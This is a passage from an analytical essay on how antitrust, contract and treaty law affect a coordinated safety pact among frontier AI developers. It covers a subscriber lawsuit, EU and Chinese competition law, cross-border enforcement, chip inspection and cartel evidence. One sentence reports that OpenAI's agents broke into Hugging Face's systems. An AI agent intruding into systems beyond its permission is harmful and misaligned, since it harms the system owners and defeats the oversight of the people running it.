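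The plaintiffs' theory of harm is also unusual, because they allege a loss of quality rather than a rise in price. They argue that a subscription buys future improvements as well as today's model, so customers who pay the same price for slower progress are overcharged. If 50 million subscribers paid $20 a month and a slowdown made each subscription worth 5% less, they would lose $150 million a quarter, which a court would triple to $450 million. That is less than 3% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, although business customers could bring much larger claims.

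To prove such a loss, the plaintiffs would have to show how fast models would have improved without the alleged agreement. They concede in their complaint that the effect has not yet shown up in products, because development takes months. METR's finding that Anthropic was recently improving its models about twice as fast as before won't help them. The plaintiffs argue that the agreement has already changed the companies' incentives to invest and release, and they are asking for an injunction as well as damages.

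An injunction could harm a real pact more than the damages would. It would end the pact for honest and dishonest members alike, so the threat of an injunction has the same effect as a chance that the contest ends. If members expected a 10% chance of an injunction each quarter, they would need to detect 35% of breaches instead of 17%.

By 3 October the plaintiffs had served all four companies, and none had responded. OpenAI's response was due on 14 October and the other companies' on 15 October. The court has set the first case conference for 23 December. As of Levine's October update, the court had not certified a class of subscribers, and the plaintiffs have not proved any of their allegations.

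Huamani reports that the plaintiffs don't object if each company slows its own work for safety, or if the companies ask Congress for regulation or even an antitrust exemption. They do object to what the complaint calls a "shortcut", in which rivals restrain one another and no single company has to answer for its own conduct. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, also argues that AI could escape human control if profit-seeking companies decide by private agreement how to keep it safe.

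### Cooperation that leaves output alone

Many safety activities that developers might do together, such as joint testing and sharing accident reports, don't limit anyone's products. Felstead thinks these activities are unlikely to raise serious antitrust concerns and that most would survive the rule of reason. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025 without a special exemption, but they used only models that were already public. Felstead suggests fear of regulators may have been one reason for that limit.

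The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 already protects some of this work. It requires courts to apply the rule of reason to qualifying joint research and standard-setting, and companies that notify the authorities can limit damages to the actual loss. The protection for joint research applies to people making or carrying out a contract, so here a written agreement reduces the legal risk. Joint testing of models would probably qualify, but an agreement to pause probably would not, because the Act excludes agreements that restrict how members market, distribute or provide their products.

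| What developers do together | Main antitrust concern | Likely risk |
|---|---|---|
| Share accident reports and safety methods | Commercial secrets may slip in | Low |
| Test one another's models | Access to unreleased models reveals plans | Low to moderate |
| Set a common standard for testing | The standard may shut out newcomers | Moderate |
| Delay releases or cap capabilities | Restricts output | High |
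| Set a minimum price to pay for safety work | Fixes prices | Very high |
| Leave business customers to one developer and consumers to another | Divides the market | Very high |

It can be hard to share information without also limiting output. If B tells A that its next model has failed a safety test, A learns about a danger but also learns that B's release will be late, and may delay its own. An accident report carries less antitrust risk if it describes the fault but not the release schedule. Monitoring a pact raises the same problem, because rivals that inspect one another's computing power and training plans see the kind of information that worries antitrust lawyers. An independent evaluator who tells them only whether each member is in good standing reveals much less, though this does not make an agreement legal if it is illegal in itself.

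Antitrust law also restricts several of the remedies from earlier examples. When B pays A to keep holding back, it is paying a competitor to compete less. If the others jointly withhold computing power from B, B may call this a boycott. A newcomer that can't get the members' safety certificate may sue them for shutting it out.

### Waiver, guidance or statute

In his September essay, Amodei asked the US government to mediate between the companies or at least enable them to talk. He said the government would not have to take part, but he wanted it to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not believe it needed to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation to begin.

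The two men may have had different activities in mind. *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that Lehane, who doesn't expect OpenAI to need a waiver, gave two precedents: airlines may share sensitive information about safety, and the Obama administration made clear that companies may exchange information about cyberattacks. Because both precedents concern information, they support joint work on accidents and evaluations but do little to justify the limits on capability that OpenAI itself proposed in November, which would restrict what developers build or sell.

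Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* also argues that developers have more room for joint safety work than the waiver debate suggests, because existing routes offer different degrees of protection.

An exemption has powerful opponents. Senator Hawley told a Senate hearing that "there is no world" in which he would give one to the most powerful companies in history, which he thinks could collude and stifle competition. FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson said he was "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for both regulation and an exemption, since the regulation could keep out newcomers while the exemption lets incumbents cooperate. Attorney General Todd Blanche declined to prejudge the matter, and Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reports that a top US official wanted to hear more about possible collaborations before judging them. By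 October the administration had taken a harsher tone, describing the companies' request for a broad exemption as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

Outside government, Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, called the proposed cooperation "a cartel by another name". In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption a ruse and propose a way to structure safety talks without one. Gomez competes with the companies he criticises, but an expert in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce survey also warns that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

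Most of those experts reject an exemption, and the most common view among them is that guidance from the authorities would be useful. Felstead also opposes a general exemption for AI companies, and suggests that new guidelines explain when a court should judge a pause by the rule of reason.

In December 2024, the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors. Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner but not yet its chair, dissented. By June 2026 the agencies had opened a joint public inquiry into new guidelines, and several submissions asked them to protect safety work among AI laboratories. In July, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) described the update as still in progress, and the experts in its November survey were still asking for guidance on AI.

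The old guidelines would need changes to be of much use. They treated a research collaboration as presumptively lawful if at least three independent research efforts outside it could serve as close substitutes. With six frontier developers, a collaboration of three would qualify but one of four would not. A safety pact works better as more developers join, so it would lose this protection as it became more effective. The presumption also didn't cover agreements that are illegal per se.

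A developer could also ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan. The department can reply that it doesn't intend to sue, that it will sue, or that it declines to say. When Felstead wrote in 2025, none of the frontier laboratories had asked, possibly because a refusal to answer would leave them worse off. A favourable letter states only the department's present intention, and the developers would have to describe the proposed pact in detail to get one.

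Neither guidelines nor a letter can stop a private lawsuit. The four subscribers in *Buist* could have sued even if every federal official had approved of pacing. Informal support from the White House also gives developers little protection. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies that had propped up gasoline prices argued that federal officials knew of their programme and had gone along with it. The Supreme Court held that this did not excuse them. The waiver Amodei wants would therefore need a basis in statute to protect his company from lawsuits by its customers.

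Congress has some narrow models for such a statute. In 2015 it exempted companies from antitrust law when they exchange information about cyber threats. Schnabel and Crane support a bill meant to keep antitrust law from deterring legitimate work on AI security risks (*Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, 2026). In July 2026, Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff introduced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act to ease safety coordination. An earlier draft from the Law Reform Institute would have exempted exchanges of "information or assistance" that help to prevent, investigate or mitigate a frontier-model risk. Under that wording, B could warn A about a dangerous capability without fear of antitrust liability, but it is doubtful whether the two could agree to stop selling models that have it.

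Felstead proposes amending the 1993 research statute to cover pauses. Developers could restrict output if they linked the restriction to a specific risk and agreed on it through a transparent, time-limited and reviewable process. This would largely remove the conflict between credibility and legal exposure, because the precise terms that now help a plaintiff would become the conditions for protection.

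Section 708 of the Defense Production Act may already give the President another way to allow a safety agreement. It lets the government arrange voluntary agreements with industry for national defence, and gives companies that carry them out a defence against antitrust claims. Felstead mentions it only as a subject for further work. Using it would require the administration to treat a slowdown as serving national defence, but President Trump wants American developers to outpace China's.

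The simplest legal answer is the fourth version of coordinated pausing, in which Congress requires developers to stop at a specified threshold. Developers would then not need an agreement with one another, and a company that obeys a binding law is not conspiring with its competitors. Felstead considers this the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term.

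## Agreements that cross borders

An act of Congress could make every developer in California pause, but it would not bind a developer in Beijing. To slow both, either the companies or their governments have to reach an agreement.

The software example relied on a single legal order. One law determined whether A and B had a valid contract, one court found the facts, and one state could take money from the loser. As Goldsmith and Levinson point out, international law has no central legislature or hierarchy of courts, and it generally binds only states that have agreed to it.

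Competition authorities in the United States, Europe and China all claim power over agreements made abroad that affect their own markets, so a pact among developers in those places has to be lawful in all three. If it has an 80% chance of being lawful in each, and the chances are independent, it has only a 51% chance of being lawful in all of them. A Californian court can order developer A to hand over its training logs but has little power to obtain logs held in Beijing, and two courts may reach opposite conclusions about the same week of testing. The court that decides the case can seize only the assets that the losing developer keeps within its jurisdiction.

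### A pausing clause between San Francisco and Beijing

Suppose A is in San Francisco and B is in Beijing, and they sign an agreement to follow a version of coordinated pausing. If an agreed evaluator finds that a new model from either company gives real help with a biological weapon, both must stop training and deploying models of that kind for 90 days. A company that carries on owes the other $200 million. English law governs the contract, and disputes go to arbitration in Singapore.

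The choice of English law makes the $200 million easier to enforce. Since *Cavendish v Makdessi* (2015), English courts have enforced an agreed sum unless it is out of all proportion to a legitimate interest in having the promise kept. American courts usually ask whether the sum was a reasonable forecast of the loss, a harder test for A to meet because most of the harm from B's breach would fall on the public. But the companies can't avoid competition law by choosing which law governs their contract. China's Supreme People's Court, for instance, lists anti-monopoly rules among those that apply whatever law a contract names.

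Now B's model fails, B keeps training, and A starts an arbitration. The arbitrators will want B's logs but can't force B to produce them. They would normally treat a refusal as a sign that the logs are damaging. B may answer that a 2021 Chinese law bars companies from giving data stored in China to foreign courts without official approval. Lawyers disagree about whether that law covers private arbitrators. If it does, even an innocent B might refuse, so the arbitrators could learn little from the refusal.

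If A wins and B doesn't pay, A can use the New York Convention of 1958. More than 170 countries have joined it, including the United States, China and every EU member, and their courts must recognise foreign arbitration awards without rehearing the dispute. A lower Chinese court needs the approval of the Supreme People's Court to refuse a foreign award. No treaty gives American court judgments similar treatment in China, so arbitration is probably A's best route. But an arbitration of this size usually takes more than a year, by which time a 90-day pause is long over and A can hope only for money.

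The Convention also lets a court refuse an award that conflicts with its country's public policy. American courts read this exception narrowly. In *Parsons & Whittemore* (1974), an American company had abandoned a paper mill in Egypt around the Six-Day War of 1967, when Egypt broke off relations with Washington. The company argued that American foreign policy had required it to leave. A federal appeals court enforced the award against it anyway, because doing so despite the quarrel between the governments would not violate basic morality and justice.

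Competition law is a better defence. The US Supreme Court allowed arbitrators to decide international antitrust claims in *Mitsubishi Motors v. Soler* (1985), but partly because American courts could review the issue when asked to enforce the award. In *Eco Swiss* (1999), the European Court of Justice treated the EU's ban on anticompetitive agreements as a matter of public policy. China's Supreme People's Court held in 2019 that an arbitration clause doesn't keep a monopoly dispute out of court. B can therefore break the clause, lose the arbitration, and then argue to the enforcing court that the pause was an illegal cartel.

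The chances of clearing these hurdles multiply. In the payoffs used before, B gains 6 by cheating for a quarter. If A can prove a breach half the time and a single court then reliably collects the fine, a fine of 12 deters B. Suppose that across the border there is a 60% chance that the enforcing court accepts the award, and then a 70% chance that A finds enough of B's assets. The chance of collecting falls to 21%, and the fine has to be almost 29 to deter B. Most arbitration awards are probably easier to collect than this, but most of them don't enforce a pause between competitors. A larger fine is also easier for B to challenge as a penalty.

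### Competition law in Brussels and Beijing

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements between companies that have the object or effect of restricting competition. China's Anti-Monopoly Law has a similar list of forbidden agreements between competitors. Both explicitly mention technology development, so a pause fits their wording even more closely than the Sherman Act's.

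| | EU, Article 101 | China, Anti-Monopoly Law |
|---|---|---|
| Wording closest to a pause | Limiting production or technical development | Limiting output; restricting the development of new technology or products |
| Grounds for an exemption | Better production or distribution, or technical or economic progress | Several, including better technology, common standards and the public interest |
| Consumers | Must receive a fair share of the benefit | Must normally share in the benefit |
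| Competition | Must survive in a substantial part of the market | The agreement must normally not restrict it severely |
| Usual maximum fine | 10% of worldwide turnover | 10% of the previous year's sales |

European law calls an agreement a restriction "by object" if it is harmful by its nature, and the Commission then doesn't have to prove its effects. A pause would probably fall into this group. The companies could still claim an exemption, which the American per se rule doesn't allow, but they would have to prove every condition, including that the pause is no stricter than necessary. Until 2023 they might instead have argued that a legitimate public aim took the pause outside Article 101 altogether, but the Court of Justice's *European Superleague* judgment that year ruled out this argument for restrictions by object.

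The condition about consumers matters most for safety. In the earlier example, subscribers lost 30 from a pause and avoided 10 in harm, while people who had never bought an AI product avoided 300. Under the Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, a benefit to society counts only to the extent that customers in the affected market share in it, so the 300 does not count and the pause fails the condition. Suppose the 300 is spread evenly over the whole population and one person in ten subscribes. Subscribers then receive 30 of it, which brings their total benefit to 40, and the pause passes. This argument becomes easier to make as more people use AI.

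China's public-interest ground covers purposes such as energy saving, environmental protection and disaster relief, and a lawyer could plausibly argue that it also covers preventing engineered epidemics. A separate ground protects China's legitimate interests in foreign trade and economic cooperation, without the usual conditions about consumers and competition. Under either ground, the regulator could accept or refuse a pact with an American company, so B would be unwise to sign without finding out what its government thinks.

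### The carmakers' agreement

In July 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for jointly holding back technology that cleans diesel exhaust. From 2009 to 2014 the two companies and Daimler had held regular technical meetings about systems that clean exhaust by injecting a urea solution called AdBlue. They agreed on the sizes of AdBlue tanks and on how far a car should travel between refills, and they shared estimates of how much AdBlue a car would use. The Commission found that each company learned from this that the others would not clean exhaust better than the law required, although all three had the technology to do so. Daimler escaped a fine of about €727 million because it had reported the arrangement.

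The Commission had never before condemned a cartel only for restricting technical development, and it reduced the fines by 20% because the case was new. AI developers can no longer argue that such a case is new. An agreement to keep models below a certain capability might infringe Article 101 even if the developers did not discuss prices or divide customers.

The analogy is weaker when it comes to harm, because a safety pact would hold back something that may make AI products dangerous, whereas the carmakers held back something that made their products cleaner. The Commission could therefore condemn the carmakers' agreement and exempt a safety pact without contradicting itself.

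A closer parallel would be an agreement on safety testing. In the earlier example, six developers bargaining for their own benefit chose two weeks of testing, when four would have been better for everyone. If they promise to test for at least two weeks, any of them can still compete by testing for four. But they are doing what the carmakers did if they also let each other know that nobody will test for more than two. The Commission told the carmakers which parts of their cooperation were acceptable: a standard filler neck, discussions of AdBlue's quality and joint work on dosing software. For AI developers, the equivalents might be common test formats, standards for evaluators and shared monitoring software.

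### When governments override a promise

Even a lawful clause works only if the developer is free to comply with it. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that a federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one in September 2026. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. A federal court in California had found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case.

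The pausing clause also requires A to be able to withdraw its similar models from every customer, possibly including the military, when B's model fails its test. A could exempt military work from the clause, but B would then have to accept that A might go on developing the same capability for the Pentagon.

The American government has also pushed in the opposite direction. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* reports that the Trump administration pressured Anthropic to disable two models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, worldwide after a hacking incident linked to China. If A had promised B's testers continuing access to such models, complying with the government could have broken that promise. The clause could excuse a company whose government prevents it from keeping its promise, but that would open the same loophole as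 excusing a chief executive whose board overrules her.

China's draft export controls would restrict what B can prove more than what it can do. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that on 16 October the commerce ministry proposed controls on 23 AI technologies. They cover the deployment abroad of models containing restricted technology but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. A foreign evaluator could therefore probably still query B's model over the internet. To check that B had stopped training, the evaluator would need training code and logs, and sending those abroad might require a licence. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the draft would also ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data. If B's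 model were in that group, B might have no lawful way to show A evidence that it had kept the pause.

For many companies, the draft is milder than this suggests. The ministry says that most AI technology will remain freely exportable and that the controls are partly meant to prevent misuse. Consultation closed on 15 November. The rules are not yet final, but exporters already have to register certain transfers. B could also reduce the problem by letting the evaluator work in Beijing and send A only a verdict.

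American chip controls limit what A can offer in return. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that in mid-November the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent. A could therefore hardly promise B shared computing power, which was one of the few benefits large enough to keep a small developer in a pact.

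### What states would inspect

Governments can remove many of these obstacles, since they write the export rules and can order their own developers to stop. In November Amodei restated his third step as American coordination with China on AI safety while "holding the line on export controls". The two governments would still have to verify each other's compliance, and most proposals for this begin with chips.

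Scher and Thiergart would have inspectors visit data centres, count the AI chips and install cameras to make sure none are removed. Inspectors could start immediately if governments let them in. Servers in known places could also verify a new chip's location remotely by timing its replies, but anyone who extracted the chip's secret key could fake them. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips through the supply chain to searching for secret data centres, partly because developers are learning to spread one training run over many sites.

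Knowing where the chips are doesn't show what they are used for. One way to check is to compare the chip-hours a data centre has available with those its register accounts for. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. Suppose its register accounts for 6.9 million, and inspectors confirm this by re-running a sample of the listed jobs in a data centre that both countries trust. If a prohibited training run needs 2 million chip-hours, the unexplained 300,000 are too few for one. But seven such data centres would together have 2.1 million unexplained chip-hours, enough for a run spread across all of them.

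A cruder method is to restrict the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips with fast internal links and a very slow link to the outside can answer users' questions but can't efficiently join a large training run. Inspectors could check the cables without seeing any code. Scher and Thiergart's report makes the more general point that physical access can often replace technical tools that aren't ready.

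Research is harder to inspect than training runs. Scher suggests search warrants approved by an international judge whom the host country has accepted. An AI system could also read all of a developer's code and tell inspectors only whether it contained prohibited research, if both governments trusted the system. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member country, which has no right to refuse. No member has ever demanded one. The right to inspect may still deter some cheating, but it deters less if countries think using it would be too great an insult.

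Scher and Thiergart think that countries with enough political will could probably verify many agreements, even if they had to do so very soon. They concede that an agreement may be unnecessary if the United States keeps its lead through strong chip controls and very strong security around its models. It could then control the frontier by regulating its own companies, at least for a while. This plan is risky because the best Chinese open-weight model is about three months behind. Export controls make a treaty easier in one way, because they concentrate chips in fewer countries and so fewer governments have to agree to inspections. They also make it harder, because China would have to open its data centres to the country that is denying it chips.

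### The incident channel and the record of treaties

The United States and China have agreed to something much more modest. After President Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, they announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the governments' separate statements. The White House refers to "SI incidents" and promises the next exchange "by November 2026", while China's State Council writes "AI incidents" and "in November 2026". ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, although some analysts considered the steps important.

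Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said the dialogue will include sharing testing methods, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that as late as 17 November, public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen two days later, and Bessent reported afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. Outsiders would find this hard to check, since an inspector can see that an officer approved a strike but not whether she considered the machine's advice.

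The incident channel is useful because it can keep an accident from turning into a conflict, and it doesn't require either country to slow down. If a Chinese developer's agents broke into American systems as OpenAI's broke into Hugging Face's, Beijing could quickly tell Washington that nobody had ordered the attack. But a government that had ordered it would deny it too. The denial would be much more convincing if Beijing also sent logs that Washington could check, which China's export rules would have to allow.

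Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022), in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, reviewed 224 studies of what treaties had achieved and pooled the results of the 82 better ones. Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, the sea and security mostly did not. Among the features that drafters can choose, only enforcement mechanisms showed potential to make these treaties more effective.

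This evidence counts against Scott and Stephan's preference for limiting coercion in many agreements between states, though not decisively. Hoffman and colleagues also found that successful treaties worked through socialisation and norms rather than longer-term legal processes. And governments choose which treaties to sign, so those that accept sanctions may already have intended to comply. If so, adding sanctions to an AI treaty would achieve less than the comparison suggests.

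Under a trade treaty, an injured country can retaliate by raising its own tariffs. An AI treaty could include a similar threat by making access to American chips depend on passing inspections. The threat would be most effective now, because it will lose its force as Chinese chips improve. Bessent says that China has ordered few of the H200 chips it is allowed to buy because it is trying to build its own, although he thinks it is many years behind.

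A treaty could also keep the pausing clause from breaching European competition law. Under the Commission's guidelines, an agreement between companies falls outside Article 101 if its sole aim is to comply with sufficiently precise requirements in a binding treaty. A and B could then coordinate to carry out a pause that their governments had already agreed to. Their governments could still leave the treaty, as the United States left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019 after giving six months' notice. That notice would at least give the other side time to prepare to resume its own work, which it wouldn't have if a member stayed in the treaty and cheated.

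## The theory's predictions tested one by one

Few agreements resemble a pact among AI developers closely enough to test the theory directly. Treaties and cartels come closest, because their members can't ask an ordinary court to enforce the agreement. Researchers have counted what such agreements contain, how long they last and why they end. These counts provide evidence on some of the eight predictions, but for the others we have to rely mainly on the worked examples.

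### What the parties write down

Prediction 1 is that parties write firm obligations about facts that the enforcer can verify and leave the rest vague. World trade law fits this only partly. Maggi (2011), in *Trade Agreements as Incomplete Contracts*, notes that governments accept upper limits on their tariffs but keep control of most domestic policies, and that they write few exceptions for changed circumstances. Horn, Maggi and Staiger (2010) explained these features without assuming that tariffs are easier to verify than other policies. In their model, a treaty costs more to negotiate and draft the more policies and circumstances it covers.

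"Trade Agreements as Endogenously Incomplete Contracts" finds that governments never gain by restricting domestic subsidies while leaving tariffs free. Leaving subsidies free can be best if countries trade little, or if a subsidy is a poor substitute for a tariff. The loss from leaving subsidies free grew as trade grew, which may explain why the World Trade Organization restricts subsidies when the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade did not. Substitution also matters for an agreement that limits perplexity, since developers could turn to reinforcement learning instead.

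In *What's Left Out and Why?*, Koremenos (2012) examined a random sample of 234 treaties and found formal punishment provisions in 46% of those on economics, 44% on human rights, 17% on security and 9% on the environment. She counted a right to complain to the UN Security Council as a punishment provision, so these shares may overstate how many treaties provide for punishment. States seem more willing to specify who will monitor compliance. In *The Continent of International Law*, Koremenos (2020) reports that just over half of the sampled treaties provide for monitoring, and that 63% of disarmament agreements give an intergovernmental organisation a formal role in it.

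Koremenos's statistical results don't settle whether verifiability explains the pattern. A strong incentive to cheat made a punishment provision about 30 percentage points more likely. Prediction 1 would suggest fewer such provisions when states could hardly observe one another's conduct, since nobody could prove a breach. Koremenos expected more of them, to make up for the low chance of getting caught. Her estimate was in the direction she expected but too imprecise to show which prediction was right.

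Violations of a treaty may be punished even if the treaty doesn't mention punishment. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has no formal punishment provisions, although some members could gain a great deal by cheating. Koremenos argues that governments left them out deliberately, understanding that they could still punish violators and could treat friends more leniently than enemies. Fourteen treaties in her sample lacked the punishment provisions that her model predicted. Their members differed unusually widely in how democratic they were, by two of the three measures she tried.

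Parties may also leave out terms that a court could easily check. Bernheim and Whinston's *Incomplete Contracts and Strategic Ambiguity* (1998) showed that this is often best when some other part of performance is unverifiable. Suppose B can save 3 by testing carelessly, which A would see but couldn't prove. A can then lend B computing power worth 5 to B. Lending costs A 1, and A gains 2 from joint research if B has tested carefully but nothing if it hasn't. A pact that obliges A to lend removes the only response A can make without proof, so B gets the 5 however it tests. If the pact instead leaves the loan to A's discretion, A lends only if B has tested carefully, and B would lose 5 by testing carelessly to save 3.

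Prediction 1 therefore holds in altered form. Without a court, a pact's firm terms cover what an outside observer can confirm, such as whether a signatory of the White House Accord has hired an auditor by 31 December. But drafting costs, antitrust exposure and the wish to keep a response in reserve also keep verifiable matters out of the text, so a matter's absence from a pact is weak evidence that it was hard to verify.

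### How long unenforced promises last

Cartels provide the best evidence on prediction 2, that a promise no court will enforce holds only if the future gains from keeping it exceed the immediate gain from breaking it. Many older cartels were legal, and their members could meet openly and penalise one another, but Levenstein and Suslow (2006) note in their survey, *What Determines Cartel Success?*, that no third party would enforce their contracts. Across the studies surveyed, cartels lasted about five years on average, though many collapsed within a year and some lasted for decades.

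Levenstein and Suslow (2010), in *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do*, followed 81 international cartels convicted in the United States or Europe since 1990. The average cartel lasted 8.1 years and the median seven. Antitrust action ended almost 80% of them, and only six broke up mainly because of cheating. Many of the others survived occasional cheating.

Producers outside a cartel could do it more damage than members who cheated. Chinese producers raised their share of the world vitamin B6 market from 3% in 1991 to 48% in 1993, and the cartel's members abandoned their agreement the next year. An AI safety agreement that left out open-weight developers could fail the same way.

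The study of 81 cartels also supports the theory's emphasis on patience. Companies close to bankruptcy were too impatient to keep colluding, while changes in market interest rates had no visible effect on otherwise stable cartels. A developer running out of money would be a poor partner in a pact, even if its leaders sincerely worried about safety.

All these figures over-represent discovered cartels. Very short cartels may end before the authorities notice them, which would make the averages too high, and the best-hidden ones may still be running. Competition Policy International's *Cartel Detection and Duration Worldwide* reports that most estimates of the share of cartels ever uncovered fall between 10% and 33%.

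The recorded reason for a cartel's end can also be misleading. When Rhône-Poulenc was in trouble over vitamins, it told the authorities about a cartel in methionine, which no longer had much effect on prices, but not about a more successful one in methylglucamine. Officially, antitrust action ended the methionine cartel, but Rhône-Poulenc disclosed it because it was no longer profitable.

A cartel with an average life of five years has about a 5% chance of ending each quarter. In the earlier four-laboratory example, a pact with that risk held if members caught a breach 25% of the time, which embedded evaluators might well achieve. The cartel record is therefore no reason to dismiss unenforced pacts. But vitamin makers could expect to sell much the same product ten years later, and they saw the gain from cooperation in their prices, whereas the gain from a safety pact is largely a disaster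 that doesn't happen.

Cartels also had time to learn. Swedish brewers negotiated for a decade without much success before forming a cartel in 1894, and the one they formed in 1906 lasted fifty years. AI developers may not get as many attempts. Prediction 2 holds, but they may not expect enough future dealings with one another to meet its condition.

### Who controls chips, weights and releases

Prediction 3 is that whoever controls an asset decides what the agreement's terms leave open. METR's experience at Anthropic fits this well, since Anthropic could redact the evidence and drop a planned check. But control over some assets is worth more than control over others.

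Computing power fits Hart and Moore's idea of ownership as the power to exclude. While one developer's training run occupies a chip, nobody else can use it, and whoever runs the data centre can cut a user off. Members of a pact could let a trustee hold the leases on some of their chips, with instructions to suspend any member that an evaluator finds in breach. A cloud company would make a poor trustee because it would lose the suspended member's business. The trustee would still need an enforceable contract, but a judge would only have to read the evaluator's finding, which is far easier than deciding from training logs whether a member cheated.

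Model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, are much harder to hold in trust because they are files that can be copied. If B deposits its weights and keeps a copy, an evaluator can examine the deposited model, but the trustee can't stop B from running the copy. Once a developer publishes its weights, as the developer of Kimi K3.1 Pro did, it can't exclude anyone from using them either.

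The hold-up problem is less severe when models are easy to copy. If two developers train a monitoring model together and each keeps a copy, neither can later charge the other for using it, but neither can punish the other by taking it away. If a pact depends on power over a large model, its members would do better to control the chips that run it than to own the weights.

Someone also has to decide whether a model is released. Hart and Moore's objection to shared vetoes, that they discourage investment, matters less here because discouraging investment in a dangerous model may be welcome. A bigger problem is that a company with a veto can sell its consent. Suppose B's new model is worth 60 to B, would cost A 20 in lost business, and exposes the public to an expected harm of 300. If A holds the veto, B can pay A 40 for its consent. B then releases the model, and each company gains 20.

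A veto protects the public only if its holder can't accept payment to waive it. A government agency or a foundation with a public purpose might qualify. The OpenAI Foundation's safety and security committee already has such a veto over OpenAI. This kind of veto would be more useful for models that customers use over the internet, because the developer can withdraw them later, while nobody can recall published weights.

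Evaluator access is simpler because developers can make it a written right. A pact could let evaluators choose their own checks. The company would still control access to its premises, but evaluators could publish the fact that it had refused a check.

The parties can also appoint someone who owns none of the assets to decide what the contract leaves open. O'Keefe's *Stable Agreements in Turbulent Times* suggests that agreements made before advanced AI arrives may stay true to their purpose only if the parties agree in advance to accept some decisions that people will make later, when they know more. His options include arbitration, dispute boards and expert determination, in which a specialist gives a binding answer to a technical question.

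In Maggi and Staiger's model of trade disputes, how much power such a body should have depends on how accurate its information is. The parties should leave gaps for it to fill if its information is accurate, write vague terms for it to interpret if its information is only fair, and bar it from doing either if its information is poor. In the model, it should never override a clear obligation. An expert panel could probably judge whether a developer ran a new kind of test properly, but it should not set limits on acceleration case by case while estimates remain as uncertain as METR's was for Anthropic.

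Such a panel might be useful even if it hears few cases. In Maggi and Staiger's model, most of the benefit comes from the prospect of an accurate ruling, which makes governments behave well without a dispute. Disputes are more frequent when rulings are less accurate, because each side is then tempted to gamble on a favorable ruling.

Prediction 3 holds for chips and for access to a company. It holds poorly for model weights, because owning them gives the owner little power to stop others from using them.

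### Threats that nobody wants to carry out

Prediction 4, that parties will renegotiate rather than carry out threats that would harm them all, holds. In the four-laboratory example, the loyal members preferred tolerating one cheat to racing. Cartel members seem to have faced similar choices. Levenstein and Suslow found that cartels were more likely to collapse if they retaliated against suspected cheats, and less likely to if they had a scheme for compensating members whose sales fell short. Retaliation may partly be a symptom of existing trouble, so the comparison probably overstates how much it contributes to collapse.

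Punishments last better if someone gains from carrying them out. If a company in the citric acid cartel sold more than its quota, the following year it had to buy from a member that had sold less. Koremenos makes a similar point about treaties. Punishments under economic treaties can often rely on market incentives, whereas a state that punishes another for violating human rights gives something up and gets nothing material in return.

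A pact on research could copy the citric acid rule. If B exceeds its allowance for capabilities research by 10 units this quarter, its next allowance could fall by 15 while those of A, X and Y rise by 1 each. A, X and Y then have a reason to insist on the penalty, and the four together do less research over the two quarters than they had agreed. The penalty comes too late if B's extra research has already given it a decisive lead. A court may also treat the allowances as an illegal restriction of output.

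Prediction 5, that message games can replace verification, is misleading. The games work only if someone can collect fines and members make no side deals, and large fines provoke retaliation. An evaluator who sees the facts and reports them to every member is safer.

### When a better rule weakens the pact

Prediction 6, that more verifiable information never hurts, fails when the parties also rely on trust. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1994), in *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, showed that a good enough enforceable contract can make every informal agreement alongside it unworkable, including one that would have produced the best possible outcome.

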